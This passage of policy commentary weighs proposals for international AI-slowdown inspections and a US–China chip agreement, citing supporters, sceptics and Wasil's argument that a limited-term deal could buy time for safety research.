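Some supporters also think the inspections would be fairly simple. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres, free to question staff and examine hardware, could make unapproved training very hard to hide. That may well be true of sites that inspectors can enter, but it does not explain why the Chinese government would admit Americans to its laboratories, or why the US government would admit Chinese inspectors.

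Sceptics doubt that a common interest in safety is enough. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware, military uses and talent leaves any US–China safety talks vulnerable to suspicion about intentions, access and verification. Wasil adds that such agreements depend on great powers' continued support, and that compliance varies with those powers' interests.

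In Wasil's view, an agreement that lasted perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years could still be useful by giving safety research more time. This lowers the standard for a chip agreement. The NPT was meant to indefinitely keep dozens of states from building a bomb. Two governments might accept inspections for ten years if each feared the other's hidden chips more than it feared inspectors in its own fabs, though neither has said publicly that it does.
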